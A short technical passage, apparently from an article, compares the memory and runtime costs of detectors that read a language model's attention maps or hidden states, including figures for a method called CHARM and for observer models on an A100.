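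Long prompts are more of a problem for memory. For a 4,000-token text, the full attention maps of Llama-2-7B would take about 33 gigabytes at two bytes per number, a thousand times as much as the hidden states from one layer. But a detector can process one layer at a time and discard most of the attention weights. When Frasca and colleagues raised CHARM's cut-off for small attention weights from 0.001 to 0.05, its average memory use fell from 1,177 to 104 megabytes, with no loss of accuracy.

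An observer avoids extracting attention but has to process the whole text again, which took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on an A100 graphics processor. A probe on the writing model's own hidden states doesn't need this second pass, and computing its score takes little more than one dot product.
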